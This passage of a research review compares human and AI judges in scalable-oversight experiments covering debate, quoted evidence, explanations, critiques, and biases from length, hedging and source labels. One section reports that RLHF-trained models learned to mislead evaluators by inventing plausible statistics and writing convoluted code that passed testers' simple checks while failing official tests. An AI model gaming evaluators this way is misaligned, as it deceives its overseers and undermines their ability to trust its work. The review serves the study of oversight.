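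The researchers who trained debaters by self-play also used only model judges. It is unclear whether any study from 2025 or 2026 has repeated the timed human test. The evidence that verifier training carries over to people therefore comes mainly from one experiment with models from 2024 or earlier.

### Weaker debaters and a different selector

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts. In a smaller experiment, with 32 questions and 519 human judgments, they tested whether debaters that were less persuasive to model judges were also less useful to people.

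The researchers had ranked debaters by Elo rating, the scale used for chess players, from their wins before model judges. If one debater's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The main GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 141. The two weaker debaters were Claude 2.1, which chose from 4 drafts and was rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which chose from 16 and was rated −60. By the formula, model judges should prefer Claude to GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo to Claude about 59% of the time.

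People were less accurate with the two weaker debaters, Claude and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the ranking would suggest. But their accuracy was nearly the same with Claude as with GPT-3.5, although those two were further apart in the ratings than Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people would rank the debaters differently, and that people and models differ in what persuades them.

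Two debaters provide only weak evidence for that conclusion. If the judgments were split evenly between the two debaters and between debate and consultancy, the judges' accuracy in debates with each debater is based on about 130 verdicts, and the difference between the two accuracies has a margin of error of around 10 points. People could have been several points more accurate with Claude without the experiment showing it.

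The experiment also measured people's accuracy rather than how persuasive they found each model. Elo ratings come from matches between different debaters, while people judged debates in which each model argued against a copy of itself. Two models can leave judges equally accurate in such debates even if one would usually beat the other. Having people judge Claude against GPT-3.5 would have tested the claim directly. The consultancies are a closer test than the debates, because a more persuasive consultant widens the gap between people's accuracy when it defends the right answer and their accuracy when it defends the wrong one. That gap was smaller for both weaker models than for GPT-4-Turbo, which is consistent with the model judges' ratings.

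Swapping one model judge for another also changed the rank of some of the 20 debaters in the tournament. The human result would mean more if people's ranking differed from the models' rankings more than those rankings differed from one another, but Khan and colleagues do not make that comparison.

Their other test kept the judge the same and changed the model that selected the drafts. When GPT-4-Base selected them, GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates less accurately than when it had selected the drafts itself, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences, which would mean that part of the benefit of selection is specific to one judge. But GPT-4-Base was so strongly biased towards the first answer that it may have been a poor selector for any judge.

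Changing the model that selected the drafts seems to have affected human judges less. In some of the pilot experiments, GPT-4-Base also selected the drafts, and people judged the finished debates about as accurately as in the main experiment. The pilots used different questions and fewer drafts, so this is only weak evidence that people gained little from having GPT-4-Turbo in particular choose the arguments.

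### Training against a stand-in for human approval

Tuning answers against a model judge can also make people less accurate at judging them. In ordinary training on human feedback, people rate only a sample of outputs. A reward model trained to predict their ratings scores the rest, so the system is tuned against a model judge that stands in for people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects human judgment.

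The researchers trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' study and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, where human verdicts were scarce, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests of their own.

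People then judged outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Questions, reward from task verdicts | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
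| Human error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. One error rate, 58.5%, is higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, even though people had the story in front of them. Most evaluators got worse at judging (71%, 76% and 90% in the three set-ups), though they put in at least as much effort as before.

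The trained models had learned to make errors that are hard to see. The trained question-answering model argued consistently and invented plausible statistics, while the original might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original program. It still passed every test that the evaluator wrote, while the original usually failed the first one.

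The programming reward was a good stand-in for people by the usual measure, correlation with human verdicts. Its correlation was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts. It predicted people's verdicts well because it missed the same faults they did, those that simple tests don't reveal, and training exploited this. High agreement with people therefore makes a model judge better at predicting their verdicts but can also make it more dangerous to train against.

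Kirchner's prover and Wen's models both learned to convince an automatic judge, with opposite effects on people. Kirchner's helpful prover was rewarded for right answers, and each new verifier was trained on the wrong solutions that had fooled the previous one. Wen's reward did not depend on whether the final answer matched the key, and it stayed fixed while the models learned to exploit it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Khan's debaters had no answer key either, but each faced an opponent who could expose a misleading argument. Selecting more persuasive debaters made GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge, while selecting more persuasive consultants made it a less accurate one.

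The main experiments don't show whether an independent model judge would also have been fooled. The reward models' scores can't answer this, because training is designed to raise them. A capable model might have caught the invented statistics by searching the story for them, or run more demanding tests on the programs. Wen and colleagues tried a different automatic check, a probe that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the programs that had misled people.

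## Experiments that add or remove quotes, sources and explanations

GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue. People checking facts gained about as much from source passages as from AI explanations, but they were less accurate with wrong explanations than with no help. Some experiments with model judges show the same effect. In another, detailed explanations made models reject correct answers.

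### What a verified quote guarantees

In Khan and colleagues' system, a program labels a quotation verified only if it matches the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program checks only quotations that a debater puts between special tags, and the judge is supposed to treat any others as unverified. Kenton and colleagues adapted these rules for their model judges.

The program rejects a quotation if even one word has been changed, but it can still verify a misleading quotation. Suppose a character in the supply-ship story says, "Nobody aboard believed the distress call was fake." A debater could quote only "the distress call was fake", and the program would verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify a question quoted as a statement. It doesn't check who is speaking either, so it would verify a character's lie just as it would the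 narrator's account.

The program also can't detect what a debater has left out, such as the refuelling in the supply-ship story. Only someone who knows the rest of the story can spot the omission, so an opponent can help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest side's use of unverified quotes contributed to only 3% of people's wrong verdicts in consultancies and to none in debates. Omitted and badly chosen quotes contributed to far more wrong verdicts.

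In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to attach quotations to its answers. People rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers caution that a source can support a false claim. These ratings also don't show whether seeing a quotation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Testing that requires showing people the same answers without the quotations.

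### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested what quotes contribute by running debate and consultancy in three versions, in which the AI systems could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, including the judge.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues call the advantage of quotes alone over the combination large. They explain that the side defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that any free prose helps that side persuade the judge. They still allowed arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read. The model judge's 76% accuracy with debate therefore came from a format they knew was not the best for it.

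The ablation doesn't fully separate the harm done by arguments from the benefit of extra evidence. If the word limits stayed the same, debaters who wrote no arguments had room for more quotes.

Khan and colleagues report that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to. They changed the prompts to reduce this but don't say how often it happened. An invented quote may have influenced the judges simply because it looked like evidence, much as a fake reference can make a claim seem more authoritative.

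The researchers did not test the three versions with people. They have only a questionnaire from the pilot stage, in which 13 of 16 respondents (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes. This doesn't show that people would do better with quotes alone, because someone who relies mostly on quotes may still need an argument to see why a quote matters, or may be swayed by an argument without noticing. We therefore don't know whether the three versions would rank the same way with people, or whether people believe unverified quotes as often as models do.

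In Parrish's one-turn debates, the nearest human comparison, people who could search the story did slightly worse with quotes and arguments than with quotes alone. The model result went in the same direction, but GPT-4-Turbo didn't have the story, and human writers had chosen the quotes people saw.

### People with evidence or explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) directly compared source passages with AI explanations. They drew 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. They split 80 online workers evenly among five conditions, and each worker judged 20 claims.

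One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, which contained all the necessary evidence 81.5% of the time. A third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of claims. The table shows each group's accuracy separately for claims GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong.

| Shown to people | AI right | AI wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
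|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |

People judged claims about as accurately overall with explanations as with passages, and took less than half as long with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently didn't notice the errors. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted the AI because they knew nothing about the topic.

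Which aid is better depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would beat passages only when the AI was right on more than about 70% of claims. This threshold is rough because each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims the AI got wrong. The 19-point difference on those claims has a margin of error of about 17 points, judging by the spread between participants.

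Of the other two groups, one saw explanations for both verdicts and the other saw the passages together with the usual explanation. Both formats reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than passages alone did.

Only the explanations stated a verdict, so the comparison mixes the effect of the AI's reasoning with the effect of its answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two effects by showing people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The fact-checker they built searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

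The claims were sentences from real Gemini responses. On the full set of 1,918, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people about 69%. Each of the ten conditions had its own group of about 72 online workers, who gave roughly 1,200 ratings on these sentences.

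| Shown to people | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly below unaided |
| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

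Quoted evidence was the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69% unaided to 73.3% (p = 0.023). It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but reduced their accuracy by as much when the AI was wrong. If overall accuracy with the reasoning and verdicts stayed near 69%, people must have been right only about 44% of the time when the AI was wrong.

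The true gain from evidence when the AI was right may be smaller than 8 points, because the reported figures don't quite match. The two unaided figures average about 67% when weighted by how often the AI was right, but Jain and colleagues give 69.3% for this group overall.

Showing the verdict alone did not significantly mislead people, but showing it with the AI's confidence did (p = 0.042). The AI's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, so people followed the AI even when they were accurately warned that it was unsure.

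Presenting two opposing outputs removed both the harm and the benefit, and people were significantly less accurate than with evidence alone (p = 0.003). This format amounts to a one-turn debate in which both sides have verified quotes. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it.

Evidence stopped helping as workers gained practice. In later experiments with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, evidence no longer helped (p = 0.647), and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004). A gain measured with inexperienced workers may therefore not apply to professional overseers.

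*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that one-sided explanations mislead people. It defines false trust as the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. False trust was 41.9% for people who saw the AI's reasoning trace and 43.6% for those who saw a summary of it. It was much higher when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it argued both for and against. The measure depends on how often the AI is wrong, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those in other studies.

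### Explanations shown to model judges

Model judges also accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation comes with them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The 180 questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it got 84 questions right and 96 wrong.

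Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers on average. They accepted 70.3% with an ordinary justification and 71.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, had no more effect than the ordinary ones (70.1%). Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, adding an explanation led it to accept the answer 36–39% of the time.

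The content of the explanation affected the judges' verdicts. With generic text that only looked like an explanation, judges accepted 10% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, every judge became more likely to reject the answer. But many judges gave a plausible description of the image more weight than the image itself.

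Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with an ordinary justification, and Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. However, plausible explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions. The eight open models changed most, with their rejection rate for wrong answers falling by about 20 percentage points. Telling judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

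The question a judge is asked can matter as much as the material it sees. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models judged explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84–89% of the explanations highly. But these ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would help the person get the request approved from those that would not. In a random pair with one of each, the helpful explanation would get the higher rating only 56–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

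GPT-6 Luna ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. Gemma-4-31B did so 92% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The first two could evidently distinguish useful explanations from useless ones, but did not do so when asked a general question about correctness. The judges were rating the explanations themselves, so the result is weak evidence about whether explanations help judges assess answers.

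Language-model judges can lean towards accepting answers even without an added explanation. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers.

### When a detailed trace makes models suspicious

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in an experiment where judges could always see the evidence against a wrong answer. Five models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, giving 4,551 usable verdicts. In one example, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The assistant recommended one in a high price tier, and the reviews shown to the judge included a complaint about an $80 "substandard meal for two".

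The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation, giving no account, a brief one or a detailed one. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated. None of these versions misled the models, which caught over 99% of wrong recommendations with and without an account. In 98% of these cases, they also named the requirement that the restaurant failed.

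But detailed accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations. Across the five models, the share rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. For Qwen3-next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate account, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. Qwen3-next-80B was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation as when it accepted one, so its confidence could not have been used to identify the mistakes.

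The reviews did not name the restaurants they described, which caused some of the wrongful rejections. In about 60% of these rejections, the model wrote that it could not match a review to a restaurant. This reason disappeared when the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review. With the most elaborate account, adding names cut Qwen's wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%. Even with names, more detailed accounts led three of the five models to reject more correct recommendations, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

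A verified quote could cause the same difficulty if the judge can't tell who or what it refers to. Chen and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so it is unknown whether unlabelled reviews or detailed accounts would make people equally suspicious.

### Comparing the effects on people and models

Accuracy alone can hide these changes. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, explanations made judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Cai and Chen both use signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells right from wrong answers from how readily it rejects answers of either kind. Write W for the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, R for the share of right answers it rejects, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean on a normal curve. Then

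discrimination = z(W) − z(R),

caution = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

Discrimination is higher when a judge rejects more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and caution is higher when a judge rejects more of both. The same formulas apply to the human studies if we count disagreeing with the AI's verdict as rejecting it, even for people who never saw that verdict. The table uses Chen and colleagues' values, with the sign of caution reversed to match the formula. We calculated the other values from the rejection rates.

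| Judge and format | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discrimination | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, claim only (Si) | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| People, passages (Si) | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| People, explanation (Si) | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| People, nothing shown (Jain) | 62% | 29% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| People, quoted evidence (Jain) | 64% | 21% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
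| 14 models, answer only (Cai) | 42% | 23% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| 14 models, explanation (Cai) | 30% | 13% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| 5 models, no trace (Chen) | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| 5 models, detailed trace (Chen) | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | 1.59 |

Explanations lowered caution for Si's human judges and for most of Cai's model judges. The drop was 0.60 for people and 0.38 for the models. People's discrimination also improved considerably, while the models' hardly changed, probably because people saw only the claim until the explanation gave them facts from Wikipedia, whereas the models could already see the image. The difference therefore doesn't show that people make better use of explanations.

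Chen's judges also had the evidence in front of them, but became more cautious. Their task was easier to check, because the contradiction was in a few lines of text. Cai's explanations contained specific reasons for the answer, such as what the image supposedly showed, while Chen's were mostly claims that the assistant had checked everything. A researcher can't assume that explanations will make model judges more accepting just because they make people more accepting.

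Raw evidence was better than explanations at helping people judge when to trust the AI. Passages and quoted evidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones with only a small loss of caution, and didn't mislead them when the AI was wrong. Khan and colleagues' ablation suggests that models also benefit more from evidence, since GPT-4-Turbo did better with quotes alone than with arguments alone. But this result covers only one 2023 model on one kind of task. Si and colleagues withheld the evidence from people, then gave them either the evidence or an explanation. None of the newer model studies did this with a model as the judge.

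The studies agree more about adding an explanation to evidence the judge already has, which mostly failed to help either human or model judges. Si's human judges did no better with passages and an explanation than with passages alone. Parrish's human judges did slightly worse when arguments accompanied the quotes, and GPT-4-Turbo did much worse. Most of Cai's models accepted more wrong answers, and Chen's rejected more right ones. One exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, which got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw explanations in Cai's main test.

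### Critiques

A critique points out possible flaws in an answer. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to critique summaries. These critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Jain and colleagues later reported that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also note that critics that find more real problems tend to report more false ones. For model judges, the May 2026 critic study found gains only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In both cases, it is doubtful that the judge adds anything if the critic alone would do as well.

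Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in fact-checking by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who had seen the quoted evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people worked without the evidence.

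## Experiments that change only length, polish, confidence or source

People rated flawed arguments almost a point higher on a five-point scale when the arguments were labeled as written by a person than when they had no label. The same labels hardly changed the ratings that three language models gave those arguments. In another experiment, adding phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", to answers lowered one model judge's accuracy by 10 points and another's by 26, but had no measurable effect on people. Testing only one kind of judge can therefore miss a weakness in the other.

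In these experiments, researchers take an answer, change one surface feature and leave its claims alone. If the verdict changes, the feature is the likely cause. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, count changes in both directions:

switch rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right),

change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong).

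A judge can change some of its verdicts without becoming less accurate overall. When GPT-4-Turbo judged one set of correct answers, confident wording changed 3.8% of its verdicts, but equal numbers changed in each direction, so its accuracy stayed at 86.5%.

Switches are harder to count with human judges, because someone who has judged one version of an answer will remember it when they see the second. Researchers usually show each version to a different group of people and compare the averages, which hides switches that cancel out.

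An experiment compares people and models directly only if both judge the same altered texts. Many results on surface features come from studies that tested only people or only models, or gave people and models different tests.

### Length and polish

Khan and colleagues began their debate experiments without strict word limits, and for a while they couldn't tell whether their changes made debaters better or only wordier. For example, debaters won more often when they revised their drafts after criticism from a second model, but the revised arguments were also much longer.

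To measure the effect of length, researchers ran a debate tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and the researchers concluded that the judge favoured longer arguments even over shorter, more truthful ones.

However, the tournament changed more than length. A debater with 300 words can fit in more quotes and answer more of its opponent's points, and a judge could reasonably favour it for that reason. Padding an argument with words that add nothing would be a cleaner test of length.

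Khan and colleagues also tested length with people, comparing arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 in a pilot of 32 questions and 578 verdicts. People's accuracy with finished debates varied by only 6 points across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so the difference between the two lengths was probably no larger. If the verdicts were split evenly between the two lengths and between debate and consultancy, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. Tripling the length had no large effect on accuracy, but the pilot could have missed a modest one.

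The human and model tests measured different things. Both sides of a human-judged debate had the same word limit, so people never had to choose between a long argument and a short one. They might also favour the longer of two arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo might be equally accurate in long and short debates when both sides are the same length. Although the results come from the same researchers, each covers only one kind of judge.

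A later pilot tested whether people did better with debate than with consultancy simply because they had more to read. With transcripts of equal length, people were still more accurate with debate, though the pilot had only 16 questions and 318 verdicts.

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI system's answer without helping them see whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 179 online participants answers to exam and trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability of being correct for 40 answers. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was.

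People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length mattered than if it didn't. There was even stronger evidence that short explanations raised confidence above the bare statement. But in random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher probability only 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. The analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

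The long explanations added reasons as well as words, but the extra reasons evidently did not help. People who know little about a subject may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Steyvers and colleagues did not have a model judge these explanations, so their result also covers only one kind of judge, but it is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo's preference for longer arguments.

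There is less evidence on polish. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in model judges, lists authority bias, in which authoritative references sway the verdict. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) tested both people and models. According to Datta and Baitalik's *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), that study found that authority and "beauty" (visually appealing presentation) biased both, and that the models were substantially vulnerable.

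### Confident and hedged wording

Lee and colleagues took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and New Bing, an early version of Microsoft's search chatbot, had given to factual questions. They used GPT-4o to make two more versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". The phrases were among the most common in real model outputs, and people corrected versions that read unnaturally. Five model judges were given the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was right. Because they could check the answer against the reference, its tone of confidence should not have affected their decisions.

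Nine people judged 100 of the same answers, with three people for each version. To make the models' results comparable with people's, the table averages the models' separate results for right and wrong answers, weighted by the number of answers of each kind.

| Judge | Plain answer | Confident phrase | Hedge | Change with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% | −0.3 points |
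| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.7% | 87.4% | 87.9% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.9% | −1.1 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.3% | 78.6% | 78.8% | −2.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 89.2% | 79.7% | −9.9 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 61.8% | −26.2 points |

Lee and colleagues conclude that people do not share the models' bias against hedges, but the human sample is small. Each version received 300 verdicts, so the drop from 87.3% to 87.0% is a single verdict. The margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points if the verdicts were independent, and it is wider in practice because only three people judged each version. People could therefore have a drop like GPT-3.5-Turbo's, though one like GPT-4o's is unlikely. On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B were about as steady as people.

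The averages understate how much hedges affected the least steady judges, because hedges made these judges reject more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's right answers when they were plain and 48% when they were hedged, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose from 47% to 87%. GPT-4o changed in the same direction, but less. On GPT-4's answers, its caution rose from −0.27 to 0.29, and it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination falling from 2.37 to 1.84.

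One possible reason is that some of the hedges sound like refusals. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" could lead a judge to mark the response as a non-answer, even though an answer follows. If so, milder hedges would do less harm.

Datta and Baitalik's results fit that explanation. They wrote 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and each answer had a plain version and a mildly hedged one, with words such as "I think" or "probably". GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and it had a reference answer.

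In a pilot with five questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the right answers when they were plain and 60% when they were hedged. But the pilot had only 20 answers of each kind, and the researchers found that some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.8% of the plain right answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones.

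Datta and Baitalik attribute much of the pilot result to bad templates, but they changed the templates and the questions at the same time, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. The final test was also very easy. GPT-4o-mini made ten errors, seven of them on a question where the answer key counted "Luna" as wrong for the Moon. Tone is less likely to affect a judge's verdict when the right answer is this clear.

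### Choosing between two answers

GPT-4o-mini still strongly favored confident wording when Datta and Baitalik asked it which of two answers was more correct and allowed it to call a tie.

| Pair of answers | Chose confident | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, confident wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

A confident wrong answer was almost never chosen over a hedged right one, but when both answers were right, the confident one was nearly always chosen. This preference is partly defensible, because a confident right answer gets a better Brier score than a hedged right one. But when both answers are wrong, the hedged one scores better, and in those cases GPT-4o-mini chose the confident one almost four times as often.

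Lee and colleagues also had models choose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, without a reference answer. When neither response had a hedge, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time. When only the right response had one, this fell to 88.3%. For Llama-3-8B, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected by chance.

They then compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both responses, one or neither might be right. Llama-3-70B preferred the stronger model's outputs 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. Hedges had barely changed this judge's accuracy on single answers, so testing a judge only on single answers can fail to show that tone affects how it ranks two systems.

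A preference for confident wording matters in debate when one debater admits the gaps in its case and the other doesn't. If a model judge rates the two sides about equal, it may choose the one that sounds surer, which would put an honest debater at a disadvantage for being candid. When two copies of the same model argue with equal assurance, the preference shouldn't consistently favour either side. Neither study had people choose between hedged and confident answers, so we don't know whether people would make the same choice.

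### When people cannot check the answer

Confidence wording had little effect on people in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where they had a reference answer. It strongly affected Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who had none. They were more confident in a model's answer when it was worded as "somewhat sure" rather than "not sure", and more confident still when it was worded as "sure". The Bayes factor was above 100 for both increases with every model and type of question.

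The two results are compatible, since people can ignore an answer's tone if they have the correct answer to compare it with. Most weak judges lack that answer and have little besides tone to judge by, so we can infer little from Lee and colleagues' human result about how hedging would affect people in a debate about a hidden story. Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the answer, not their verdicts, and had no model judges. Comparing people and models directly would require giving both the same hedged answers without a reference answer.

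Confident wording can also be evidence that an answer is right. Lee and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. But a real system may hedge because it is more likely to be wrong, and a judge who ignored those hedges would be ignoring useful evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues tested what would happen if wording matched a model's internal confidence, which they took from the probability the model gave its answer. They set two thresholds and kept only the human responses where the wording fitted the rule:

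- "not sure" if the model's probability was at or below the lower threshold;
- "somewhat sure" if it was between the two;
- "sure" if it was above the upper one.

People's confidence then followed the answers' accuracy more closely than it did with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that the model's answer is doubtful doesn't show which of the other three is right. In a debate with two answers, doubt about one is evidence for the other, so honest hedges might help more there.

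People and models may also use doubt differently when they read it in a conversation. Donkers and Ziegler (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse*, had 122 people and several models rate the same AI-written social media posts about universal basic income. Each participant had a matching persona calibrated to that person's rating habits.

Both people and models could tell polarised posts from moderate ones, but in the most extreme cases the models rated them more than six times as far apart as people did. People who saw more uncertainty in the posts also saw less polarisation, while the models' ratings showed no such link. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) shows that people notice expressions of doubt. Its participants saw much less uncertainty in polarised discussions, by 1.26 standard deviations.

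Donkers and Ziegler's comparison is direct, but the ratings concern polarisation, for which there is no answer key. The link between uncertainty and polarisation comes from a statistical model of people's ratings, so it doesn't show that adding a hedge to a particular post would have made people see it as less polarised. The study also gives another reason for caution about personas, because calibrating a model to a person's rating habits did not make it combine cues as that person did.

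### Source labels

The largest direct comparison concerns labels that identify who wrote a text. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recruited 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news articles were. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each person saw either one of four labels on every comment or no labels. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels and instructions.

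In the table, the figure for sound comments is an average over all labels, because people rated these comments similarly whatever the label. The models' figures are also averages over labels.

| Judge and label | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
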